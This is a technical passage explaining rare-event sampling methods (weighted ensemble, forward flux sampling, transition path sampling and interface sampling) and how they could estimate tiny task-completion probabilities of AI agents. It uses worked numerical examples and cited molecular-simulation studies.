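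The error is larger when walkers in the same bin have different chances of success. Suppose that at each resampling, half of the attempts on schedule have a 20% chance of passing the next stage and the other half have none. If both kinds share a bin, the squared relative error is 85/N, which is a relative error of 65% with 200 walkers. If the evaluator can tell them apart and gives nearly all the walkers to the promising kind, the squared relative error falls to 50/N, or a relative error of 50%. Unlucky merging accounts for only 4/N of the 35/N difference. The other 31/N arises because half the walkers continue from states with no chance of passing.

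### The best bins and numbers of walkers

Aristoff shows that, for a given set of bins, the first term is smallest when the number of walkers in each bin is proportional to W × √U, where U is now the average over the bin's walkers. A bin with a tenth of another bin's weight should get as many walkers if its U is a hundred times larger. A bin of failed attempts has U = 0 and should get the minimum of one walker. The same calculation applied to the large-N formula gives α proportional to π × √(U + V), which also accounts for the spread within the bin.

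With the best allocation, the first term is never larger than in direct simulation. Weighted ensemble outperforms direct simulation if the reduction in the first term exceeds the second term, which direct simulation does not have.

Aristoff illustrates the gain with a system of three states. It moves from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 to state 3, each with a small probability δ. Otherwise it stays in or returns to state 1, and it always returns there from state 3. The goal is to estimate the fraction of time the system spends in state 3, which is about δ². With one bin per state and equal numbers of walkers, the variance after T steps is about 6δ³/(NT), compared with about δ²/(NT) for direct simulation. At δ = 0.001, direct simulation has about 167 times the variance of weighted ensemble. Numerical trials agreed with both formulas. Equal allocation works well here because the bins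 match the states exactly, so V is zero.

For a rate from a steady flow, the right guide is the expected time to reach B rather than the committor, because a walker that falls back to A will try again. Aristoff and Zuckerman's strategy therefore uses a function of the *local mean first-passage time*, the average time to reach B from a given state. Ryu, Russo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management* that the passage time and the committor can differ when a system has several barriers to cross. The passage time then changes most at the highest barrier, while the committor emphasises the barrier farthest from B. For an agent with a budget, the committor remains the right quantity.

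The local passage times are not known beforehand, so Ryu and colleagues estimate them from a first set of runs with ordinary bins. They group the states into many small clusters and measure how much weight moves from each cluster to every other in one interval. Solving the resulting equations gives each cluster an average time to B and a variance like U. They then order the clusters by passage time and draw the bin boundaries so that steady-state probability × √variance, summed over the clusters in a bin, is the same for every bin. Each bin gets the same number of walkers. This puts many narrow bins on the uphill side of the barrier, where a run can easily go either way.

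In earlier tests on simple models, optimisation had reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10,000, but the gains for proteins were more mixed. Ryu and colleagues started with bins based on the average distance of the atoms from their folded positions. In a simplified model of Trp-cage, a very small protein, the optimised bins gave less scattered rates for both folding and unfolding, over 20 runs of each kind. There was no clear gain for the fragment NTL9 in a low-friction solvent, where four of five ordinary runs folded, compared with three and two of five in two optimised versions. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the interval was too short for their model of the dynamics.

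With friction similar to that of water, 14 of 20 ordinary runs and all ten optimised runs produced folding events. If optimisation made no difference and each run had a 70% chance of folding, all ten would fold about 3% of the time. Among the runs that folded, the estimated rates spanned 35 orders of magnitude for ordinary runs and 12 for optimised runs. That is a large improvement, but a single optimised run still cannot be trusted to give the right order of magnitude. The estimates are unbiased in principle once the flux is steady, but when they scatter this widely, a few very large values dominate the average and a typical run gives a rate that is much too low.

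The optimisation is also limited by the quality of the first set of runs. The 20 ordinary runs took 627 hours, and building the model from ten of them took about 190 more. Ryu and colleagues know of no test that would reveal whether the first runs had missed an important route to B. An evaluator who has never seen an agent come close to finishing would have the same difficulty, because they would have no data for estimating the later committors.

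### Fixed times compared with interfaces

Because weighted ensemble resamples at fixed times, jumps in the order parameter are not a problem. An attempt that goes from 40 passing tests to 150 in one step is placed in a higher bin at the next resampling. The bins also do not need an order, so an evaluator could group attempts by both the number of passing tests and the overall design of the program without deciding which designs are further along.

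Weighted ensemble misses progress that is lost again before the next resampling. If an attempt reaches 150 tests at step 130 and falls back to 40 by step 200, the evaluator never copies the better state, whereas forward flux sampling would have stored it at the crossing. Shorter intervals reduce this loss but add resamplings, each of which can add to the second variance term. Whatever the interval length, the evaluator needs to check for arrival in B at every step, because it may otherwise overlook an agent that finishes the program and then breaks it before the interval ends.

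Forward flux sampling works on one interface at a time, while weighted ensemble maintains walkers in every occupied bin, including those near A. This takes computing time, but in a steady-state calculation it means new attempts keep starting, so the result depends less on the first few states to advance.

Ryu and colleagues also compare the ideal boundaries for the two kinds of method. Methods that use interfaces to follow complete paths to B should place them where the committor is constant and space them so that each stage covers an equal amount of progress. Weighted ensemble measures a flux over time, so its bins should follow the local passage time and each contribute an equal amount of variance.

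Both methods produce correlated successes. Ten walkers may reach B and all descend from one attempt with a lucky start, so treating them as ten independent successes would greatly underestimate the error. Here too, it is safer to measure the error by repeating the whole calculation.

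## Transition path sampling

Unlike forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble, transition path sampling starts with a complete successful run and produces others by replacing part of it. Dellago, Bolhuis, Chandler and colleagues introduced the method in 1998. The user must define A and B but doesn't need an order parameter to collect successful runs.

### A chain of whole runs

Transition path sampling moves at random from one entire successful run to another, much as an ordinary simulation moves from one state of a molecule to the next. At each step, the program makes a trial run from the current run, then either switches to the trial or keeps the current run. The sequence is a Markov chain because each run depends only on the one before. The aim is for every successful run to appear in the sequence as often as it would among the successes of a very long direct simulation.

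Those frequencies are the path ensemble. If a run X consists of the states x₁, x₂, … x_L, starts in A and ends in B, its weight is

weight(X) = ρ(x₁) × p(x₁→x₂) × p(x₂→x₃) × … × p(x_(L−1)→x_L)

where ρ(x₁) is how often the first state occurs and each p is the probability of one simulation step. Runs that do not go from A to B have a weight of zero.

The chain produces the right frequencies if it can reach every successful run and if, once the frequencies are right, it switches from any run X to any other run X′ as often as from X′ to X. The second condition is detailed balance, applied to the chain of runs rather than to the system. The user satisfies it by choosing the right rule for accepting trials, whether or not the system itself has detailed balance. When the program rejects a trial, it counts the current run again, because leaving out these repeats would distort the frequencies.

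### The two-way shooting move

The usual way to make a trial run is the *shooting move*:

1. Pick one of the L states of the current run, each with the same probability. This is the shooting point.
2. Change the velocities of the atoms at that point. Darve and Ryu (2013), in *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states*, point out that this is unnecessary if the motion is random, because new random numbers give a different run anyway.
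3. Simulate forwards from the shooting point until the system enters A or B. Then reverse the velocities and simulate backwards in time until it enters A or B.
4. Join the two halves. Reject the trial if it does not go from A to B. If it does, and it has L′ states, accept it with probability min(1, L/L′).

The rule in step 4 follows from detailed balance. Because the motion is reversible, the weight of a run can be written from the viewpoint of any of its states. For the shooting point s, it is ρ(s) times the probability of generating the backward half from s, times the probability of generating the forward half from s. The old and new runs both pass through s, so their weights share the factor ρ(s). The probability of proposing the new run is 1/L, for picking s, times the probabilities of generating the two new halves. Multiplying the weight of the old run by the probability of proposing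 the new one gives

ρ(s) × (old halves) × (new halves) × 1/L

and the reverse switch gives the same expression with 1/L′. The two differ only in the chance of picking s, and accepting with probability min(1, L/L′) makes up the difference. If the current run has 400 states, the program always accepts a successful trial with 350 and accepts one with 500 four times out of five.

The program can use this rule to stop long trials early. In *A Novel Path Sampling Method for the Calculation of Rate Constants*, van Erp, Moroni and Bolhuis (2003) draw the random number α for the accept-or-reject decision before the trial begins. The program would reject any trial longer than L/α, so it stops the trial at that length. With L = 400 and α = 0.5, it stops at 800 states.

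In an older version of the method, all runs have the same fixed length. L/L′ is then always one, so the program accepts a trial if and only if it connects A to B. The disadvantage is that each run spends time in A and B that is irrelevant to the crossing.

Most failed trials start too close to A or B. From a state with a committor of 0.5, the forward half has an even chance of reaching B. Because the motion is reversible, the backward half also has about an even chance of ending in A, so roughly a quarter of the trials succeed. From a state with a committor of 0.01, only about 1% succeed. Recent versions therefore estimate the committor during the calculation and shoot mostly from states where it is near 0.5.

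### What the standard method assumes

Transition path sampling needs no prior knowledge of how the transition happens, but it does not work for every random process. The shooting move requires simulating backwards in time, and the derivation of its acceptance rule relies on the same stationary distribution ρ applying to the old run and the new one. The toggle switch satisfies neither condition.

Simulating only forwards does not solve the problem for a system like the toggle switch. One-way shooting, a common variant, picks a direction at random and replaces only the part of the run on that side. With only forward moves, the first state of the run would never change. Replacing it would require drawing a new starting state in A with the correct frequency, which is unknown for a nonequilibrium system. Allen and colleagues therefore call transition path sampling unsuitable for such systems,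 although they mention that a nonequilibrium version exists.

In 2001, Crooks and Chandler proposed a version of transition path sampling that alters the *noise history*, the list of random numbers used in a simulation with random pushes, instead of altering a state. From a given starting state, the same list always produces the same run. The random numbers are independent draws from a distribution the programmer chose, so their probabilities are known even when the frequencies of the system's states are not.

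For a process with a fixed start and a budget of 1,000 steps, the program could store the random numbers for all 1,000 steps of a successful run, including any steps after the run reached B. It would then pick one step at random, draw new numbers for it, keep all the others, and recompute the run from that step onwards. If the new run also reached B within the budget, the program would accept it. The list always has 1,000 entries, so the program would not need to correct for length.

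*Meta-work and the analogous Jarzynski relation in ensembles of dynamical trajectories* (2014) uses an adapted form of the procedure, in which the acceptance rule depends on a run's duration instead of whether it reaches B. The program can stop recomputing as soon as the new run coincides with the old one again, because the remaining random numbers will produce the same events.

Changing one step and keeping the later random numbers may produce a run that stays close to the old one and so has a good chance of also succeeding. This would help because path sampling becomes very inefficient when runs are long, as *Preserving Correlations Between Trajectories for Efficient Path Sampling* (2015) explains. In that study, similar random noise kept long runs similar in a lattice model of a magnet, where each site has only a few possible values, but not in a fluid of moving particles.

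An agent may behave more like the fluid. If it issues a different command at step 50, the language model reads different text from then on, and the same random numbers can produce different words. The evaluator would also have to control the random numbers of both the model and its environment, and rerun the agent from step 50.

### A forward-only version for an agent

An agent's run starts from a state that the evaluator chose, so ρ(x₁) is the same for every run and drops out of the weight. This removes the need for backward simulation. The evaluator can use the following move:

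1. Take a successful run of L steps and pick a number k from 0 to L − 1, each with the same probability.
2. Keep the first k steps, restore the snapshot taken after them, and let the agent continue with new random numbers until it completes the task, fails or exhausts its budget. The budget has to include the k steps that the evaluator kept.
3. If the new run fails, keep the old one and count it again. If the new run succeeds after L′ steps in total, accept it with probability min(1, L/L′).

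Write *head* for the probability of the first k steps, *tail* for the probability of the old continuation and *tail′* for that of the new one. The weight of the old run is head × tail, and the probability of proposing the new run is (1/L) × tail′. Detailed balance requires

head × tail × (1/L) × tail′ × accept(X→X′) = head × tail′ × (1/L′) × tail × accept(X′→X)

Everything cancels except the lengths, so accept(X→X′)/accept(X′→X) = L/L′, and the rule in step 3 has this ratio.

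A small example lets us check the rule by hand. Suppose an agent finishes in one step with probability 0.1, reaches a halfway point with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails. From the halfway point, it always finishes in the next step. One-step and two-step successes are equally common, so the chain should spend half its time on each.

From a one-step run, the only possible k is 0. The new attempt is a two-step success with probability 0.1, and the program accepts it half the time, so the chain switches with probability 0.05. From a two-step run, the program picks k = 0 half the time. The new attempt is then a one-step success with probability 0.1, which the program always accepts, so the chain also switches back with probability 0.05. If the program accepted every success, the chain would switch from a one-step run to a two-step run with probability 0.1 and spend two-thirds of its time on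 two-step runs. In general, accepting every success weights each run by its length, so an evaluator would overestimate how long successful attempts take.

### Why the opening steps rarely change

The probability that a trial from step k succeeds is the committor of the state at that step. The committor is high near the end of a successful run, but near the beginning it is almost as low as the completion probability.

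Suppose that each of the five stages in the earlier event with probability 0.00001 takes 200 steps, and that a stage's outcome is decided at its last step. The program restarts in each stage a fifth of the time. A restart during the last stage succeeds with probability 0.1, during the fourth with probability 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001 during the first. About one move in 45 succeeds, but only one in 500,000 replaces any part of the first stage, so the overall success rate makes the method look more efficient than it is.

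Restarts are shorter than complete attempts, about half as long on average if failed runs continue until the budget is exhausted. So 500,000 moves take about as much computing as 250,000 attempts from the start, and direct simulation would produce two or three independent successes in that many attempts. A chain of 10,000 moves will produce about 200 different endings. They will almost certainly all share the same first stage, and there is about an 80% chance that they will all share the same second stage too.

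Restarting more often from early steps does not help much, because the committors of those steps stay the same. A program that always restarted from step 0 would be doing direct simulation. Two-way shooting avoids the problem for molecules because it can replace the beginning of a run from a point near the middle, where the committor is moderate. An agent cannot run backwards, so the evaluator needs either successful runs with different beginnings or a way to bring in new beginnings from easier goals, as described below.

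Even with two-way shooting, successive runs in the chain resemble each other. Negedly, Falkner and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*, identify this as the main limit on the method's efficiency and say that it makes it hard to explore several mechanisms. Each new run also has to wait for the previous one, which limits parallel computation. Many chains can run at once, but chains that start from the same run share its features until they move away from it.

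Forward flux sampling builds its runs from scratch, so Allen and colleagues expect it to explore more widely, though it may repeatedly use computation on dead ends. For an agent, the forward-only chain would mostly avoid dead ends in the early stages, but only because it would hardly explore those stages.

### Where to shoot from

Most shooting points are poor, but two methods tend to keep them near the barrier between A and B, where trials often succeed, without requiring the committor. *Aimless shooting* starts the next trial from the last successful shooting point or one close to it. *Spring shooting*, a one-way version, favours small shifts back along the run before a forward trial and small shifts forward before a backward trial.

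Falkner, Coretti and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling*, found that the original versions of aimless shooting and spring shooting give biased path ensembles when runs can vary in length. Aimless shooting accepted every successful trial, omitting the factor L/L′. Spring shooting also omitted this factor, and it had no way to return to the previous combination of run and shooting point, which detailed balance requires when each shooting point depends on the last. Peters, who helped devise aimless shooting, and Bolhuis, who helped devise spring shooting, are co-authors of the paper.

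They tested the methods on a particle that moves at random along a line between two wells, separated by a barrier of about five times the thermal energy. This system is simple enough for a long direct simulation to supply the correct path ensemble. They ran 24 simulations of 500,000 trials each and discarded the first 1,000 trials from each simulation. Ordinary two-way shooting, with every state equally likely to be the shooting point, reproduced the correct ensemble. The original aimless and spring methods reproduced neither the positions that the runs visited nor the lengths of the runs.

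The corrected versions of both methods matched the reference, but they converged more slowly than ordinary two-way shooting. Sampling all shooting points correctly sometimes requires moving the point away from the barrier, and trials then fail one after another until small shifts bring it back. Ordinary shooting picks a new point independently each time, so a bad choice affects only one trial.

The size of the original methods' errors depended on the system. Spring shooting's errors shrank when the barrier was high, which explains why its first tests looked correct. Falkner and colleagues think that the qualitative conclusions of earlier studies may remain largely valid, since the biased and correct distributions overlapped a good deal. Users can correct existing aimless shooting results by weighting each run by 1/L, provided that the shooting points moved reversibly. Falkner and colleagues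 could not derive such a weight for the original spring shooting.

Fixed-length aimless shooting, which starts trials from points a set distance on either side of the run's midpoint, does not have this bias. But if the runs are much longer than the crossing, the midpoint is often deep inside A or B, and the method is no more efficient than uniform shooting.

An evaluator might also want to restart agents from some steps more often than others, which changes the acceptance rule. If the program picks step k of run X with probability s(k | X), the length ratio becomes s(k | X′)/s(k | X), where X′ is the new run. Suppose that every successful attempt at the rewriting task must compile, pass 50 tests and pass 100 tests. The program could restart from the first arrival at one of these three milestones, each chosen with probability 1/3. The old and new runs share that arrival, and the program is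 equally likely to choose it in either run, so it should accept every success, whatever its length. But this chain would never change anything before the agent's code first compiled, so the evaluator would also have to include some restarts from earlier steps.

### Why successful runs alone give no rate

The chain visits only successful runs, so it contains no information about how many attempts fail. Suppose a faulty server ends 999 of every 1,000 agent runs at the first step. The successful runs look exactly as they would without the fault, apart from that step, but the completion probability is 1,000 times smaller.

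The fraction of successful shooting moves does not give the probability either, because every move restarts from a state on a successful run. Such a state is more likely to lead to success than a typical state the agent reaches after the same number of steps. In the five-stage example, one move in 45 succeeds, compared with one complete attempt in 100,000.

To get a rate, the user must connect the successful runs to ordinary ones through intermediate groups. *Using Bayes formula to estimate rates of rare events in transition path sampling simulations* (Terrier, Marinica and Athènes, 2015) describes the original procedure, in which all runs start in A and have a fixed length. The first group contains all such runs, wherever they end. Later groups contain only runs that end within a set range of the order parameter, and the ranges move closer to B until the last group contains only successes.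 The program samples each group separately by path sampling, then uses the overlaps between neighbouring groups to calculate how rare each is compared with the first. This gives the probability of being in B after a given time, and the rate is how fast that probability grows after the initial irregularities die out. This procedure therefore needs an order parameter to calculate a rate, although transition path sampling can collect successful runs without one.

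### Transition interface sampling

van Erp, Moroni and Bolhuis replaced these groups with interfaces. The result, *transition interface sampling*, uses the same rate formula as forward flux sampling but estimates the probability of getting from one interface to the next in a different way.

For interface i, transition interface sampling considers all runs that leave A, cross interface i, and end either at interface i+1 or back in A. The program takes one such run and makes others with shooting moves:

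1. Pick a state on the current run at random and change the velocities.
2. Simulate backwards, and reject the trial if it reaches interface i+1 before A.
3. Simulate forwards until the system reaches interface i+1 or A, and reject the trial if the complete run never crosses interface i.
4. Accept with probability min(1, L/L′).

The estimate of P(i+1 | i) is the fraction of runs in this chain that end at interface i+1. Unlike the earlier sample, this one includes failed runs, which is why the method gives a rate.

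The main difference from forward flux sampling is that transition interface sampling also simulates backward in time. This lets it replace the beginnings of its runs at every interface, while forward flux sampling cannot revise them once it has passed the early interfaces. Backward simulation requires reversible motion, so Darve and Ryu recommend forward flux sampling for nonequilibrium systems.

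van Erp and colleagues compared their method with the original rate calculation on a molecule of two atoms that can be compact or stretched, surrounded by a simple fluid in two dimensions. The original calculation requires the user to choose a time t′ at which to compare the groups of runs. The computing times below, relative to transition interface sampling, are those needed to bring the error of each part of the calculation to 2.5%.

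| Method | Rate (× 10⁻¹³) | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, t′ = 0.1 | 6.0 ± 0.5 | 13 |
| Original method, t′ = 0.3 | 5.8 ± 0.1 | 2 |
| Original method, t′ = 1.0 | 5.9 ± 0.4 | 17 |
| Original method, t′ = 2.0 | 6.3 ± 0.5 | 55 |
| Transition interface sampling | 5.9 ± 0.2 | 1 |

The two methods' rates agree, and the new method is about twice as fast as the best version of the old one. Its runs stop as soon as they reach A or the next interface, while the old method's fixed-length runs continue inside A and B. The difference in speed would be much larger with a badly chosen t′. The comparison covers only one very simple system.

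A later variant saves more computation when the system wanders slowly across a broad barrier. In *Rate constants for diffusive processes by partial path sampling*, Moroni, Bolhuis and van Erp simulate only short pieces of each run near an interface, assuming that the system's future doesn't depend on how it got there. Computing time then grows in proportion to the barrier's length instead of the square of its length. The assumption would be hard to defend for an agent, because its context records almost everything it has done.

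An evaluator could combine interfaces with the forward-only move. Each chain would then sample attempts that reach a given number of passing tests, and the first chain would consist of new attempts from the start. The program could also exchange runs between chains, an improvement that Allen and colleagues mention for the molecular method. Suppose a run in the 50-test chain reaches 100 tests. It then qualifies for the 100-test chain, and any run in that chain has already passed 50 tests, so the two can change places. The program continues the first run until it reaches the next interface or fails, and cuts the second back to the point where it reached 100 tests. These exchanges can move new beginnings from the easy goals, where they take little compute to produce, to the hard ones.

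### The first successful run

Transition path sampling needs one successful run before it can start. If the completion probability is 0.00001, direct simulation takes 100,000 attempts on average to produce one.

People who simulate molecules often force the first crossing from A to B. They may raise the temperature or pull the molecule with an artificial force, then use the resulting run to start a chain under normal conditions. The first run doesn't have to be typical, because the shooting moves gradually replace all of it. The user discards the early part of the chain, as Falkner and colleagues did with their first 1,000 trials. In transition interface sampling, the chain for each interface can start with a run from the previous chain that reached that interface, so nobody has to force a complete crossing.

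For an agent, the nearest equivalent to an artificial force is a hint. The evaluator could tell the agent which design to use for the new program, save a successful run, and delete the hint from the record. The remaining steps might be extremely unlikely without the hint, but the run is a valid start for the chain as long as they are possible. However, the forward-only move hardly ever replaces the opening steps, so nearly every later run would keep the agent's early decision to use the right design. The evaluator would then be studying how an agent finishes the task once it has made that decision.

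Forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble are safer sources of starting runs, since both produce complete successful runs without hints. In the five-stage example, 200 forward flux trials per stage yield about 20 successes. The evaluator can start a separate chain from each, although several may descend from the same early attempt. The chains would supply many more endings for those runs, but the number of different beginnings would still depend on the forward flux calculation.

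## What a poor order parameter does to each method

Forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble give the right probability on average with any order parameter, and transition path sampling collects successful runs without one. But a single calculation that uses a poor order parameter can be wrong by a factor of 100 without any visible sign of error.

### Why the committor is the ideal order parameter

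Imagine that an evaluator knew the committor of every state and placed interfaces at committor values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A run has to pass the 0.01 interface on its way from the 0.001 interface to B, so

0.001 = (chance of reaching the 0.01 interface) × 0.01

Every state at the 0.001 interface therefore has the same 10% chance of reaching the next one, so it doesn't matter which states the program stores, and one works as well as a thousand. The landscape variance is zero, and luck at one interface doesn't affect the chances at the next. The only remaining error comes from chance in the individual trials. This assumes that the committor changes in small steps. If an agent can double its chance of success with one command, states that have just crossed an interface will still differ somewhat in their chance of success.

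The committor's value at the start of the task is the completion probability, so an evaluator who knew the committor would not need the calculation. In practice, the order parameter is a guess, and it is a good one if states with the same value have similar committors. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor choice wastes computation on stored states with little chance of getting further, and can give wrong results if the program samples few paths.

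### Two kinds of state at one interface

Suppose that an evaluator places an interface at 100 passing tests in the rewriting task. Of the attempts that get there, 99% have written separate code for each test, which cannot be extended much further, and their committor is 0.000001. The other 1% have a sound design and a committor of 0.01. The average committor is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

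and 99% of it comes from the sound attempts. The number of passing tests cannot distinguish the two kinds.

If the evaluator stores 50 arrival states, the chance that none of them is sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The table shows the evaluator's results if the rest of the calculation were perfect.

| Sound states among the 50 | Chance | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0.000001 | about 100 times too low |
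| 1 | 30.6% | 0.000201 | twice too high |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.000401 | 4 times too high |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 0.000601 or more | at least 6 times too high |

The estimates average to the true value, but no single calculation can produce it. The most likely result is that all 50 states are of the poor kind. They then all have the same chance of success, so the evaluator measures a landscape variance of zero. This makes the most likely result look the most trustworthy, even though the true relative error is about 140%.

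### Forward flux sampling loses the rare kind

A stored sound state may still have no descendants at the later interfaces. Suppose both kinds of attempt have a 25% chance of reaching the next interface, because code written test by test keeps working for a while. The program runs 200 trials from the 50 stored states, so a single sound state gets an average of four trials and one success. The chance that it produces no successes is 37%. Overall, the chance that no sound state is left is about 61% at the first interface, 73% at the second and 79% at the third.

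Once the test-by-test programs stop improving, a calculation without sound states will probably record no successes and give an estimate of zero. The method is still right on average because it picks stored states at random, so sound ones get an average of 1% of the trials, the same as their share of real arrivals. The rare calculations that happen to keep many sound states give estimates that are far too high, which offset the low ones.

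The same is true of *adaptive multilevel splitting*, a related method that repeatedly discards the least advanced runs and replaces them with new runs branched from more advanced ones. Bréhier, Lelièvre, Rousset and colleagues proved in 2016 that a general class of these algorithms is unbiased.

### Weighted ensemble can be worse than direct simulation

The choice of bins does not bias weighted ensemble, and Aristoff proved that the same holds for nearly any rule for copying and removing walkers. A rule can therefore favour the wrong walkers and still give estimates that are correct on average.

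Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 attempts at an easier version of the rewriting task and resamples once, halfway through. At that point, 10% of the attempts pass many tests with test-by-test code and have no chance of finishing. The other 90% pass few tests but each have a 1% chance of finishing, so the overall completion probability is 0.9%.

In direct simulation, 900 attempts continue with a 1% chance of success each, which gives nine expected successes and a relative error of 33%. In weighted ensemble, an evaluator who trusts the test count might give 900 walkers to the high bin and 100 to the low one. The expected number of successes is then one, the relative error is about 100%, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no success. The evaluator would need nine times as many walkers to match the relative error of direct simulation. Splitting the walkers equally between the two bins would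 reduce this factor to 1.8, so an even split limits the damage from a misleading order parameter.

Protein simulations show milder versions of this mistake. Ryu and colleagues used a simplified model of the Trp-cage protein with 10,500 structures and known probabilities of moving between them, so they could calculate the exact average time to reach the target from each structure. Each of their ordinary bins mixed structures that were close to the target in time with others that were far from it. Estimates varied less with bins based on the exact times than with bins based on approximate ones. In the folding simulations, this difference came from grouping structures into clusters, not from a shortage of data.

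### Transition path sampling can stay on one route

A misleading order parameter can't distort the path ensemble of transition path sampling, but the chain may never leave the type of success it started from.

Suppose 99% of successful attempts translate the program by hand, file by file, and 1% write an automatic translator first. The evaluator's only successful run uses a translator. Only a restart from a step before the agent chose this approach is likely to change it. If those steps are 1% of the run and their committor is 0.0001, at most one move in a million will change the approach. Restarts from later steps often succeed and produce thousands of different runs that all use a translator.

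Two-way shooting has a similar problem in molecular simulations when a high barrier separates two routes. Allen and colleagues say that transition path sampling and transition interface sampling both have difficulty finding routes they have not yet visited, although exchanging runs between chains can help. Forward flux sampling can in principle explore all routes, but Allen and colleagues expect the order parameter to be crucial here too.

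Transition interface sampling uses an order parameter, but unlike forward flux sampling it can replace the beginnings of its runs. A chain with no sound state among its first 50 runs can therefore still find one later. In the example with two kinds of state, about 1% of the runs in the chain would have a sound design. Measuring this share would take many hundreds of moves, and more if successive runs resemble each other.

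### Cases from molecular simulation

In *Rate constant and reaction coordinate of Trp-cage folding in explicit water* (2008), Juraszek and Bolhuis calculated the folding and unfolding rates of the protein Trp-cage with transition interface sampling. The folding rate agreed reasonably well with experiment, but the unfolding rate was ten times too high. When they repeated the calculation with forward flux sampling, the results differed by four orders of magnitude. They think the probable cause is forward flux sampling's greater sensitivity to the order parameter.

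They also tested many combinations of variables against the successful runs. The best description of progress needed both the helix's distance from its folded shape and the whole protein's distance from its folded shape. An order parameter that uses only one of these would group together structures with different chances of folding. Allen and colleagues discuss an incorrect forward flux rate that Juraszek obtained for a protein with several folding routes. They mention another possible cause of the error: the states stored at the first interface may not have been varied enough.

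Two years later, *Kinetics and mechanism of the unfolding native-to-loop transition of Trp-cage* (Velez-Vega, Borrero and Escobedo, 2010) used optimised forward flux sampling to study part of the unfolding of the same protein. The calculated rate agreed well with the measured unfolding rate, and the simulated paths passed through structures consistent with earlier studies of this transition. This is evidence that the method can work for a protein if the user tunes it.

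Sear found a simpler failure in 2008, which Allen and colleagues describe. In his model of nucleation (the first stage of freezing or condensation), the state has only two coordinates, one of which changes much more slowly than the other. Forward flux sampling can give the wrong rate if the order parameter is based only on the fast coordinate. The system crosses the first interface many times before the slow coordinate has moved much, so the stored states all have similar values of the slow coordinate and the method misses important paths.

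Storing more states from the same short run would hardly help Sear's calculation. Agent evaluations are less prone to this problem, because an evaluator can collect 50 arrival states from 50 separate attempts. But if the 50 states descend from only five attempts, they may reflect only five different early decisions.

A poor order parameter does not always cause trouble. In the genetic toggle switch, the difference in protein numbers leaves out which protein is attached to the DNA, even though the switch usually cannot flip until the dominant protein detaches. Forward flux sampling still gave the same rate as direct simulation. A likely reason is that this hidden variable changes quickly, unlike the one in Sear's model. A protein pair stays attached for only about one unit of time on average, so which protein was attached in a stored state soon stops mattering.

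Evidence from freezing liquids is also mixed. Hussain and Haji-Akbari, in *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019), call forward flux sampling "fairly robust" to a poor order parameter but say that nucleation still requires a local one. The usual choice is the number of molecules in the largest crystalline cluster. An order parameter that counts crystalline particles in the whole liquid gives the same value to one crystal of 100 particles and to 20 scattered groups of five, although the large crystal is much more likely to keep growing.

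However, *Homogeneous nucleation under shear in a two-dimensional Ising model* (Allen, Valeriani and colleagues, 2008) had used a global order parameter without difficulty. The system was a grid of sites that can each point up or down, and the order parameter was the total number pointing up. Allen, Valeriani and colleagues argue that the choice of order parameter should not affect the rate if the program stores enough states at the first interface, but they note that others had run into sampling problems with global order parameters.

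Cluster size has its own drawback, because it can jump past an interface when two clusters merge. Haji-Akbari found in *Forward-Flux Sampling with Jumpy Order Parameters* that jumps of this kind sometimes made conventional forward flux sampling underestimate nucleation rates by several orders of magnitude. An order parameter that tracks the committor well can therefore still give a wrong estimate if the program does not handle jumps.

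### Several order parameters at once

If an evaluator can recognise a sound design, the example with two kinds of state becomes much easier. The evaluator collects 5,000 arrivals at 100 passing tests and finds about 50 with a sound design, enough to estimate their 1% share with a relative error of about 14%. All further trials can start from those 50, because leaving out the others makes the estimate only 1% too low. The evaluator still needs thousands of arrivals, but these are much easier to collect than complete successes.

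With two or more continuous variables, the interfaces can be curves or surfaces. Allen and colleagues give the example of a Z-shaped route on a map with coordinates x and y. A run moves right along the top of the Z, left down the diagonal, and right along the bottom, so x rises, falls and rises again, while y hardly changes along the top and bottom. Neither coordinate, nor any weighted sum of the two, measures progress along the whole route.

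One solution is to choose a chain of reference states, called beads, that follows the route from A to B. The program assigns each state to its nearest bead and places an interface wherever the nearest bead changes. The interfaces follow the Z if the beads do, but fit it poorly if the beads lie on a straight line from A to B. The user therefore needs some idea of the route first, and can find it by running repeated simulations and moving the beads each time.

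Allen and colleagues add that with many variables the interfaces may become very convoluted, so the user still has to choose a few variables beforehand. For an agent, the evaluator would also have to define a distance between two half-finished programs, and there is no obvious way to do this.

Allen and colleagues say it is not clear whether any single order parameter can sample two routes well at the same time. *Contour forward flux sampling*, by DeFever and Sarupria (2019), places interfaces along several variables at once. *Exact rate calculations by trajectory parallelization and twisting*, by Vanden-Eijnden and Venturoli, generalises forward flux sampling and transition interface sampling to interfaces that runs can cross in any order, which would suit a task with two routes that have different milestones.

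Weighted ensemble can use several variables without changes to the method, but the number of bins grows quickly. Ten ranges for each of three variables make 1,000 bins, and four walkers in each would require up to 4,000 walkers. Extra variables also help only if they include the one that matters. If the evaluator records the number of passing tests, the program's length and the number of steps used, sound designs may still fall in the same bins as the others.

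### More stored states and independent repeats

When nobody knows which variable is missing, the evaluator can store more states. In the example with two kinds of state, storing 300 states instead of 50 reduces the chance that none is sound from 60% to 5%. But the relative error from this source is still 57%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 10,000 states, because the evaluator needs about 100 sound ones.

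Independent repeats of the whole calculation show how much the results vary, but a few repeats may all give the same wrong answer. If an evaluator runs the 50-state calculation three times, there is a 22% chance that all three runs give 0.000001. Ten repeats would typically include six results of about 0.000001, three of about 0.0002 and one of about 0.0004.

The evaluator should take the ordinary mean of these results, which is about 0.0001 and correct. The median is 100 times too low. Averaging the logarithms, as an evaluator might do when results span several orders of magnitude, gives about 0.000009 on average, more than ten times too low. Discarding the highest result as an outlier would also bias the estimate downwards. The ordinary mean of ten repeats still has a relative error of about 44%.

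Repeats also can't reveal states too rare for any of them to include. If sound designs made up one arrival in 10,000 but almost always succeeded, the average committor would be about 0.0001. Ten repeats with 50 states each would all miss the sound designs 95% of the time, and their results would agree closely.

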